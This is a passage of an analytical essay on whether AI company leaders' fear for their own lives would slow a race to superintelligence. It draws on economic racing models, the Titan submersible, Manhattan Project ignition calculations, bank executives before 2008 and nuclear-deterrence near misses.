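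The firms in the model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also took losses to society into account, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both always race. The leaders' concern for their own lives would enter the model in a similar way.

The example can be roughly extended to include a leader's wish to survive. Suppose the leader values their own life at k times their stake in the company, and this ratio stays the same as the company grows. The lower cutoff then falls from 5% to 5%/(1 + k). For the founder who spends 100 times the average, Jones's formula put the value of their life at about $1.8 billion if risk aversion (γ) is 1, and about $117 billion if it is 2. If their stake is worth $14 billion, like an Anthropic co-founder's, the cutoff would be about 4.4% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. The wish to survive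 might barely change the race, or it might make pacing possible at about a tenth of the risk otherwise needed.

### How much faster do competitors go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. In the scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they reach that goal in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the speed that is best for the three companies together, they take 69 months, and the risk is 6%.

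The companies go faster than this for two reasons. Arriving earlier gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, although one of the three will win it however fast they go. Each company also counts the loss of its own business in a catastrophe but ignores the losses its speed could cause its rivals.

How much each reason contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the harm its speed could do to the others, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap and the uncounted harm to others for about 35%. In a version where racing carries a 25% risk, the shares are 44% and 56%.

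Fear of death doesn't remove the externality, because executives who fear for their own lives may still ignore the lives of people at rival companies. That fear might make them care less about the prize, but the companies in Gan's model don't take their leaders' lives into account.

All these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the prize makes up half of what the companies have at stake. He then sets how much an early arrival improves a company's chance of winning at a level that leads the three racing companies to put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Gan therefore assumes companies race this fast and works out what could explain it. If racing carries a risk below about 12%, no contest in the model, however intense, can explain that speed.

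More competitors make the race more dangerous in this scenario. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. With three companies, requiring each to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, because they respond by going faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it leaves companies free to choose their speed.

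The race slows to the coordinated pace if every company publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, because then no company can get ahead. In practice, companies would probably publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the level the rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve.

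Still, cutting the risk of death by 18 percentage points would matter a great deal to anyone who wants to live. Under Gan's formulas, a leader would rather slow down alone than race if they valued their own survival at more than roughly 30% of what their stake in the company would be worth with everyone alive. This assumes that rivals respond as before and that the risk is very high, as in his scenario. A leader who thought the danger was small would gain much less from slowing down.

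### Why the models disagree

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both describe competitors who share the danger and want to be ahead. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe never slows the race, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, enough danger rules out permanent racing. The models differ mainly in what happens to a developer who waits.

In Tan's model, the rival deploys immediately, with the same probability of disaster, so a developer who waits gives up the prize and is no safer. This is the strictest form of replaceability. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival has already accelerated is in the same position, and c makes no difference to its choice. Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race has begun. He argues that in a race already under way, each side should assume the other is accelerating.

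Fudenberg and Koh argue that the rival has profits to lose too, so it may prefer to pace its development once it has caught up with the leader. The danger also starts to fall when the leader slows down, because it depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety.

Tan's assumption makes most sense at the very end of a race, when two companies have finished their systems, nobody can undo a deployment, and the winner takes everything. Even then, it leaves out the possibility that both hold back. In the example where V is 10 and D is 100, a company loses 13 on average by deploying first and nothing if neither deploys. His model also assumes that longer safety research makes a system safer, so the companies would reduce the danger if both waited. The cancellation effect means that fear won't restrain a company that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but the company could be wrong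 about its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit the years before that point better, provided that progress is gradual, companies can see what their rivals are doing, and coming second is still profitable. Anthropic's success suggests that a company could start late and still compete, at least so far. But if companies come to believe that a small lead in getting AI to improve AI would become permanent, or if they keep their best systems secret for longer, they could start racing again even though their leaders fear death as much as before.

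## Were inventors who risked their own lives careful?

The models in the previous section assume that developers who fear a disaster take it into account. The few inventors who have staked their lives on their own technology give some evidence of whether people do. These cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember inventors whose inventions killed them and rarely hear of those who got frightened in time and gave up. The cases therefore can't show how often risking their own lives makes people careful, but they show some of the ways it can fail to.

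### The *Titan* submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded more than 3,300 metres down, near the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built the submersible. He was risking his money as well as his life. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he had advanced the company $1.85 million in the year before the accident.

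*Titan* had a carbon-fibre hull, and several experts doubted that the material could withstand repeated deep dives. The table lists some of the warnings Rush received and what he did about them. The last warning concerns a second hull, which replaced the first after a crack appeared.

| Date | Warning | Rush's response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention and asked for more tests of the hull | Fired him within a week |
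| March 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging him to follow industry safety practices | Phoned to complain and said he was leaving their association (he had never paid to join) |
| April 2019 | A submarine owner who dived with him heard noises like gunshots and suspected a flaw in the hull | Planned up to five more dives, partly to collect data on the noises |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering refused to approve dives to the *Titanic* | Scheduled more test dives, and later fired him |
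| May 2019 | An inspection found a crack about four feet long | Wanted to grind it out and dive again in three weeks |
| July 2022 | The second hull made a loud bang, and its sensors then recorded a lasting change | Kept diving |

OceanGate cancelled its 2019 expedition to the *Titanic*. Its director of engineering testified that he had blocked it, so an employee's veto may have done more to keep Stockton Rush, the chief executive, alive that year than Rush's own fear of death. Rush left the engineering director's post vacant for the 2023 season.

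Rush doesn't seem to have believed he was in much danger. In the January 2018 meeting with David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, he said, "I have no desire to die," and called the project "one of the safest things I will ever do" (The Express Tribune, *OceanGate CEO claimed "no one is dying under my watch"*, 2024). He also mentioned his granddaughter and said, "I am going to be around" (Jalopnik, *'No-One Is Dying' Said OceanGate Boss*). He was arguing with a critic, so he may have sounded surer than he felt. But he also complained that people had been telling him all along that the project wouldn't work, and an inventor who has heard many wrong predictions of failure can easily dismiss a correct one.

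Rush's confidence rested partly on sensors that recorded sounds and strain in the hull. He said they would give ample warning, particularly if the hull became noisy after a quiet period. The second hull became quiet in 2021 and much noisier in 2022. By his own rule, he should have stopped diving. An engineer who had worked on the system told investigators that it could help people decide before a dive whether the hull was still fit to use, but wasn't designed to predict a sudden failure during the dive. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rush also refused to install an audible alarm.

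Investigators differ on how much the company understood. After the loud bang in 2022, OceanGate's team decided it wasn't a serious problem, according to GeekWire. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that flawed analysis had left the company "unaware" that the hull was damaged and needed to come out of service immediately, as Good Morning America reports. The U.S. Coast Guard says that Rush chose to ignore the warnings because of financial pressure, the demands of the expeditions and overconfidence. If the NTSB is right, fear of death couldn't have made Rush stop using the hull, because he didn't know it was damaged, but the Coast Guard's account suggests that he may have knowingly accepted some extra risk to save his company.

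The way OceanGate stored *Titan* suggests that the company underestimated the danger. The submersible spent most of the winter before its last expedition in an open car park in Newfoundland, where rain could soak it and then freeze. OceanGate was offered a protective cover for $1,750 but never accepted. Rush may not have known about the offer, but anyone who thought their life depended on the hull's condition would have had a strong selfish reason to pay for a cover.

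Rush's wish to live may have made him somewhat more careful at the start. OceanGate first sent the first hull to 4,000 metres with nobody inside. Rush then took it to 3,939 metres alone, and took passengers to a similar depth only after that. A sensible test programme might have followed this order anyway. Lochridge wanted more testing, because other manufacturers pressure-tested a hull before building the rest of the submersible around it.

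After the solo dive, OceanGate announced that it had completely validated the design. But surviving one dive is weak evidence that a hull will survive the next if each dive damages it. A hull that can survive exactly 30 deep dives will pass 30 tests, then fail on the next dive, killing everyone aboard.

Rush's presence could also have misled his passengers, who might naturally have assumed that the chief executive wouldn't pilot an unsafe vessel. The puzzled reader in *Making Sense of the Death Race* similarly doubts that AI developers would build something likely to kill them. Rush's willingness to dive was good evidence that he thought *Titan* was safe, but a poor guide to whether he was right.

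### Pilots who share their passengers' fate

Other submersible pilots also die if their hull fails, and the U.S. Coast Guard says that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record before *Titan*. One would expect such a record if people are careful when their own lives are at risk. But the Coast Guard partly credits established protocols for deep-sea diving, which OceanGate didn't follow. For example, no outside organisation had certified *Titan*. Pilots of the certified passenger submersibles in Hawaii and Guam need a mariner's licence, a medical examination, a background check and drug tests.

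Rush had the same personal stake as these pilots, so their stake alone can't explain why they were safer. He also differed from them in using a new kind of hull and in running a company that was short of money, but outside checks would have made it much harder for him to act on his own judgement of the hull. He was also willing to get around such checks. The Coast Guard found that he had obtained a mariner's licence by claiming that *Titan* measured 26 tons, when it probably measured about four. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists weak regulations and voluntary guidance among the safety problems.

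Airline pilots have always risked dying in the same crashes as their passengers, yet flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s. Pilots' wish to live can't explain the improvement, because it was just as strong then. Better engines, training, air traffic control and accident investigation are more likely causes. Pilots' fear of death may still help these measures work, by making them more willing to follow a checklist or report a fault.

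The du Pont family, who made gunpowder in Delaware in the 19th century, lived beside their mills. They built many of the mills with three thick stone walls and a light side facing the river, so that an explosion would blow outwards over the water. They had a financial reason to do this as well as their own safety, because an explosion could destroy neighbouring mills and kill skilled workers. Explosions still killed many workers and some members of the family, but the du Ponts kept making gunpowder.

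### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, investigated a danger that would have killed them along with everyone else. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned.

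Teller took his worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, a fusion authority who led the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then asked Emil Konopinski to work on the problem at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In a 1991 interview quoted by the physics forum user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire.

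The calculation compares the energy that heated air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose by radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain were larger than the loss; otherwise the air would cool and the fire would go out. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the loss was always larger, even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than it probably does. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, but only to about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees.

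Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. Even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, fast electrons would lose further energy to light, which would prevent a chain reaction. So the physicists had several safety margins, and the margin of 1.6 applied only to conditions that no planned bomb could create.

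Some uncertainty remained. The report is dated a year after the first test in July 1945, so it can't show exactly how much the physicists had established before the test. Even in 1946, they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In their summary, they first say only that a chain reaction isn't "likely" at any temperature, and they call it impossible only after adding the last safety margin.

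Teller's colleagues treated him very differently from how Rush treated Lochridge. They investigated his objection, and he helped write the report that answered it. But it isn't clear that the physicists checked because they feared for their own lives. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of such a disaster, because accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. He was concerned for everyone, and someone with no fear for their own life could have shared that concern. Taken literally, his rule would have stopped the project, because a calculation based on incomplete measurements couldn't show that the chance was exactly zero.

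The check also took only some of the physicists' time, and the result allowed them to carry on building the bomb. Nobody had to choose between their own safety and beating Germany, so we don't know whether the physicists would have stopped if Konopinski had found a 1% risk. There is a selection effect too, because nobody would be alive to record the mistake if they had been wrong.

### The danger nobody had thought of

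In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers thought that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fuel for fusion, much faster than they had thought possible. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

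Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. The Bravo designers were wrong by a factor of 2.5, which makes the safety factor of 1.6 look less comfortable, but the two numbers measure different things. The designers' 6-megaton prediction was their best guess, whereas the 1.6 came from assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. If the designers had assumed that lithium-7 would react as strongly as possible, they might have planned for a much larger explosion.

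The designers had no particular reason to question their assumption about lithium-7. The people downwind were in more danger than they were, but the designers wouldn't have discovered their mistake just by being in more danger themselves. Fear can make people investigate a danger they already suspect, as Teller did with nitrogen, but it does much less when they are sure that a component is harmless.

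Rush is a harder case, because people had repeatedly warned him of the danger and he still didn't believe them. Optimism bias may be part of the reason, since it tends to be stronger when people think they can control the outcome, and Rush was both the boss and the pilot. Risking his own life gave him a reason to want the truth about his hull, but he also badly wanted the hull to be sound. A warning that might save his life also threatened his company, and he could avoid that conflict by deciding that the warning was wrong.

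AI developers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more have beliefs closer to Teller's than to Rush's, so their wish to survive should make them want to check. But Konopinski could work out an answer from fairly well-understood physics without slowing the project. Nobody can yet calculate a safety margin for superintelligence, and a company that tests for one may lose its lead. A company under that pressure could start to treat its tests as OceanGate treated its sensors, as a reason to continue regardless of the results.

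Developers also can't test for a danger that nobody has imagined. The usual defence is to leave a wide margin for error, for example by clearing a much larger area around a bomb than the expected explosion requires. For an AI company, this might mean increasing a system's abilities in small steps and stopping to study it after each one, even when every test has gone well. That would be expensive, and developers who think they have dealt with every serious danger won't see it as a way to save their own lives.

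## Did bank executives' own money restrain them before 2008?

The banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 allows a test of whether people with more to lose are usually more careful, which stories about individual inventors can't show. Dozens of American banks went through the same crash, and their chief executives had very different amounts of their own money at stake. Losing a fortune is less serious than dying, but an executive whose fortune consists of a bank's shares still has a strong selfish reason to keep that bank from collapsing.

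Before the crisis, banks bundled home loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments, which is called securitization. When house prices fell and many borrowers stopped paying, these investments lost much of their value, and banks that had kept a lot of them lost enormous sums. Many people blamed bad incentives. The economist Alan Blinder argued that bank executives stood to become fabulously rich if their bets succeeded and would still be rich if they failed. Another explanation is that the executives had plenty to lose but may not have seen the crash coming.

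If bankers were reckless because they had too little to lose, we would expect AI developers who would die in a catastrophe to be much more careful. But having more to lose might not have helped if the bankers were mistaken about the risks.

### How a stake in a bank can encourage risk

Owning shares in a bank gives its chief executive a reason to be prudent. One who owns $50 million of the shares loses $25 million if the price halves. Ordinary shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but the chief executive often can't or doesn't, and may therefore refuse risks that the other shareholders would welcome.

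Options encourage more risk. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If that price is $40, the holder gains $20 when the share rises to $60, and gets nothing whether the share falls to $30 or to zero. Large swings in the share price therefore make options more valuable.

Leverage, or borrowing to invest, has a similar effect on ordinary shares. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, of which it has borrowed $95 billion. The remaining $5 billion belongs to the shareholders. The bank now considers a gamble that is equally likely to add $10 billion to its assets or to destroy $12 billion. If it wins, the shareholders have $15 billion. If it loses, they have nothing, and the lenders are $7 billion short. The gamble loses $1 billion on average, but the shareholders gain $2.5 billion on average because the lenders bear much of the loss. (If the lenders are depositors with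 government insurance, taxpayers may bear it instead.)

A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may still take more risk than is good for the public. But one with a fortune invested in the bank has a reason to turn down even a gamble that favours shareholders, because losing the whole fortune would hurt more than tripling it would help.

### Banks whose chiefs had more to lose

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks, including investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They added up the shares and options each CEO held at the end of 2006 and calculated how much the CEO would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. They then checked whether banks whose CEOs had more at stake did better between July 2007 and December 2008.

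Before 2008, the median bank chief executive held $35.6 million in shares and options in their own bank, about eight times a year's pay, and 21 chief executives held more than $100 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had about $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman had $912 million. A 1% fall in the share price would have cost the median chief executive almost half a million dollars.

Banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake did no better in the crisis, and some of the evidence suggests they did worse. If one chief executive stood to gain about 4.7 times as much as another from a 1% rise in their own bank's share price, the first one's bank could be expected to return 9.6 percentage points less to shareholders, after adjusting for bank size and a few other differences. Its return on equity was also about 10.5 points lower. The results were similar without the investment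 banks, so Cayne's Bear Stearns and Fuld's Lehman Brothers don't explain them.

Bonuses and options don't explain why some banks did worse than others either. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary did no worse after the economists adjusted for other differences, and neither did banks whose chief executives would have gained more from swings in the share price. This is evidence against blaming the crisis on executives' pay.

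The finding that larger stakes went with worse results is less secure than the finding that they didn't help. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, they found no reliable link with shareholder returns. Risk-taking may also partly explain the larger stakes. A chief who had taken big risks on housing for years would have owned more valuable shares by 2006, because those risks had paid off until then. The economists adjusted for each bank's share returns in 2006, but not in earlier years.

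### Why didn't they sell?

Most bank chief executives didn't save their own money, which they would have done if they had known that a crash was coming and didn't care what happened to their banks. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008 they sold only about 2% of their shares, and new grants roughly replaced what they sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for transactions that would have protected the chief executives against a fall in the share price, which executives are legally required to report, and found none.

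The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares alone, about half of what those shares had been worth. The median loss was about $5.1 million, or roughly two years of a typical chief executive's pay. Many of their stock options also became worthless.

The economists infer that the chief executives took risks they thought would benefit their shareholders and themselves, and were surprised by the outcome. Company rules can't explain why they kept so many shares, because the rules typically required holdings worth three to five times salary, and the median chief executive held more than 25 times. Some may have kept their shares out of loyalty, or because suddenly selling everything would alarm investors and perhaps attract a lawsuit, but these seem weak reasons to lose tens of millions of dollars if they expected a crash.

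However, bank chiefs' behaviour doesn't show that they thought a crash was impossible. Suppose a chief believed there was a 90% chance that the shares would rise by 10% and a 10% chance that they would lose half their value. The expected return would still be 4%, so a chief who didn't mind the risk would keep the shares. There is strong evidence that bankers weren't sure a crash was coming, but some of them could have recognised a smaller chance of one and accepted it. AI leaders who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and keep building have made a similar decision.

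### Money they had already taken out

The stakes at the end of 2006 also leave out what executives had already been paid. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) examined the pay of the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman from 2000 to 2008. The executives had collected large cash bonuses, which nobody took back when the firms collapsed in 2008, and had sold large amounts of shares. The three researchers concluded that news reports were wrong to assume, as they commonly did, that the executives had been ruined along with their firms. Commentators had used that assumption to argue that pay couldn't have caused the problem. In a newspaper article on the study, *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, the researchers write that the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by, their leadership".

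Suppose an investment earns a bank $100 million a year for five years and loses $1 billion in the sixth. An executive who gets 5% of each year's profit as a bonus collects $25 million, while the shareholders lose more than $500 million overall. If nobody can reclaim the bonuses, the executive may favour the investment even knowing that the loss is likely.

This weakens the inference from the executives' losses. Fuld could lose most of $912 million and still be rich, so the loss was less frightening than its size suggests. Someone who already has enough money for life may be willing to gamble the rest, even after noticing some danger.

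But the money Fuld and Cayne took out doesn't show that they expected a collapse. Rich executives often sell some shares to avoid having everything in one company, and if these two had known what was coming, they would have had good reason to sell their remaining shares, which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The study also covers only two firms, chosen because they failed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Paid to Fail* (2010), a summary of the research, discusses whether the firms' risky decisions came from hubris and errors of judgment or from flawed incentives. The pay records show that the incentives were worse than people had assumed, but not what the executives believed.

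### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studies beliefs more directly, by looking at whether people who worked in securitization bought or sold homes of their own. Their bonuses didn't depend on these personal decisions. If they had known that house prices were about to crash, they should have sold, or at least avoided buying more.

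The economists took the names of 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and others below the top level, whose work included pricing bundles of mortgages. The economists compared them with 400 analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in real estate. They matched the lawyers to the managers by age and location. The analysts worked for similar financial firms, and their incomes had also been rising. Public records showed which homes people in all three groups had bought and sold.

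The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in the last years of the boom. A sale counts only if the owner didn't replace the home within about six months.

| Transaction | Year | Securitization managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
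| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years. Many of these differences could be due to chance, but the 2005 gap between managers and analysts probably wasn't. That gap was also wider in Southern California than around New York, though the Californian sample is small. House prices rose and fell more in California, so anyone who understood the bubble should have been especially careful there. Over the whole period from 2000 to 2010, the managers' property dealings went significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers.

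Larger bonuses may explain some of the purchases. Among people who bought homes, the managers' average income rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom years, compared with 16% for the analysts. But someone who expected a housing collapse should also have expected those bonuses to stop. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought more modest homes relative to their income than the others did. From 2007 to 2009, the managers were also quick to sell homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had counted on the high pay continuing.

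The study tests whether the managers were fully aware of an imminent crash, and they almost certainly weren't. Like the evidence from the bank chiefs' shares, it can't rule out that they saw a small chance of one. A house with a 90% chance of rising by 10% and a 10% chance of falling by 30% is still a good investment on average. The economists also couldn't see the managers' other investments, although betting against house prices was difficult at the time. And the managers' homes provide little evidence about the riskiest mortgages, since people on their incomes didn't take out such loans.

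Their bosses could have known more, but it isn't obvious that they did. Cheng and colleagues chose to study middle managers partly because they were closer to the housing market than chief executives. They also quote Joseph Cassano, whose division of the insurer AIG had guaranteed many of these investments. In August 2007, he told investors that it was hard even to imagine a reasonable scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on them.

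### Can bad incentives cause bad beliefs?

Together, the studies suggest that mistaken belief was the main reason bankers' own money didn't restrain them. But incentives may have helped produce the mistake. A manager whose bonus depends on selling mortgage bundles has a reason to believe they are safe, and to avoid looking for evidence that they aren't. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish this kind of wishful thinking from an honest failure to foresee the crash.

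The managers lost money on their own homes either way. If a bonus has persuaded someone that house prices won't fall, they will act on that belief at home as well as at work. Optimism about their own prospects could have the same effect without a bonus. Stockton Rush, who badly wanted his submersible's hull to be sound, may have talked himself out of being afraid in much the same way.

Owning more shares might not have given bank chiefs a reason to look harder for hidden dangers. A chief with a larger stake loses more if a hidden danger causes losses, but also gains more from doing what investors currently want. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chiefs with large stakes took the risks they thought investors would welcome.

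### Bankers who married at the right time

Evidence from New England after the American Civil War suggests that some bankers become more careful when they have more to lose. Under the old marriage law, a husband generally controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could pursue it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect, so a banker's liability if his bank failed depended partly on when he had married.

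Suppose two bankers each own $10,000 and each marry a woman who owns $10,000. The one who married before the law could lose the couple's full $20,000 if his bank did badly. The one who married after it could lose only his own $10,000, and his family would still have his wife's money to live on. Both would gain the same amount if their banks did well.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by these two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after one of the laws passed borrowed more relative to their own funds, put off admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most.

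The wedding date works as a natural experiment because few bankers can have chosen it so they could run a bank more recklessly years later. By contrast, a chief executive's stake in 2006 depended on how the bank had been run. Men who married later may also have been younger, and perhaps bolder as a result, but youth alone wouldn't obviously explain why the effect was largest where the law gave the most protection.

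Personal losses restrained bankers in New England, but large stakes apparently did nothing in 2006. One reason is that shares bring gains as well as losses, while the New England laws changed only what a banker could lose. In the earlier gamble, a chief executive who owns 1% of the bank gains $100 million if it succeeds and loses $50 million if it fails. Owning 2% doubles both amounts, so the gamble remains just as attractive on average. But if the chief executive also has to pay 1% of the lenders' $7 billion loss, failure costs $120 million and the gamble is no longer worth taking.

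The other reason is that the New England bankers must have understood much of what they were doing. Fraudulent loans are made deliberately, and a banker who delays admitting a loss usually suspects there is one. Liability can discourage people from taking risks they know about, but it would have done much less to deter a manager in 2005 who didn't think house prices could fall nationwide.

### From losing a fortune to losing a life

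The bad incentives in banking mostly don't apply to AI developers when the risk is extinction. Limited liability lets shareholders leave part of a loss to others, but no law can limit what a developer loses by dying. A banker could also set bonuses aside before the crash, whereas a developer can't set aside years of life. In these respects, developers' stake in survival is more like the New England bankers' liability than like Fuld's shares, and it should make them more careful about dangers they recognise.

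In smaller disasters, developers' position is closer to that of the bankers at Lehman. A founder who sells $1 billion of shares this year keeps the money even if the company's system helps someone attack a power grid next year.

Mistaken beliefs about risk are just as dangerous when the stake is a life. Suppose a developer would accept at most a 2% risk of death and thinks a new system carries a 0.1% risk. If the true risk is 10%, it is five times the most they would accept, but they will launch the system anyway. They would have to value their life about 20 times as highly, relative to what they hope to gain, for a perceived risk of 0.1% to deter them. Correcting their estimate would stop them without changing what they value.

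AI leaders have one advantage over the mortgage managers, since many of them already say the technology could kill everyone. But a general belief may not affect a particular decision. Bankers in 2006 knew that banks sometimes fail and house prices sometimes drop, but they apparently didn't believe that the investments they had just made were about to go bad. An AI executive can likewise sincerely fear superintelligence in general and still think that the model due for release next month is safe.

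## Does nuclear deterrence show that shared danger produces restraint?

Heads of nuclear states know that a hydrogen bomb is dangerous, whereas mortgage managers could believe that house prices wouldn't fall. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If leaders held back because a nuclear war would ruin them too, AI developers might hold back for the same reason. Shah expected even more restraint with AI, because an AI disaster would hurt the people who caused it without anyone having to retaliate.

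### Why striking first stopped making sense

Suppose two hostile countries each have 100 missiles on open launch pads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy all of the other's. Whoever attacks first wins, so each country has to worry that the other is about to attack, even if neither wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot out of fear that the other will.

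The United States and the Soviet Union escaped this position by putting missiles in submarines and concrete silos. If a surprise attack destroys only 90 of the enemy's 100 missiles, the attacker may lose ten cities. Strategists call the surviving missiles a secure second strike, and when both sides have one, the result is mutual assured destruction. Each country's survival then depends on not attacking. Each can also risk waiting, because an enemy attack wouldn't take away its ability to hit back.

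The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the danger of nuclear war makes nuclear states careful even when their leaders aren't especially wise. Leaders often start ordinary wars because they misjudge who will win. When a war could turn nuclear, they don't need to judge their odds precisely, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything they could gain.

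Scott Sagan, who later debated Waltz on the subject, objected that governments don't handle nuclear weapons as a single rational person would, because they rely on large organisations with routines, blind spots and faulty alarms. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and sounded the alarm. This set off other alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighter planes to take off, and their pilots assumed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

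### Three near misses

Two days later, American ships and planes near Cuba were hunting the B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. It had to surface that night to recharge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on, firing their cannons past it, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the Americans were attacking. He called for an emergency dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still outside and saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

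How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain. The story of the stairway comes from the captain of a different submarine. Arkhipov, who was there, spoke publicly about that night in 1997 but left out his own role. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) states that the captain and the political officer both agreed to launch, and that Arkhipov talked the captain out of it. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit, remembered Savitsky shouting, "We will die but we will sink them all." In Orlov's account, translated by the National Security Archive, Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface.

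On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm if he had passed it on, so we can't say that he alone prevented a war.

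Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke his colleague Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was about to phone the president, determined that the United States should hit back, when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames a training tape that someone had loaded into the warning computers, which happened in November 1979. But a faulty computer chip caused a similar alarm the following June, and accounts differ on which night Brzezinski got the calls.

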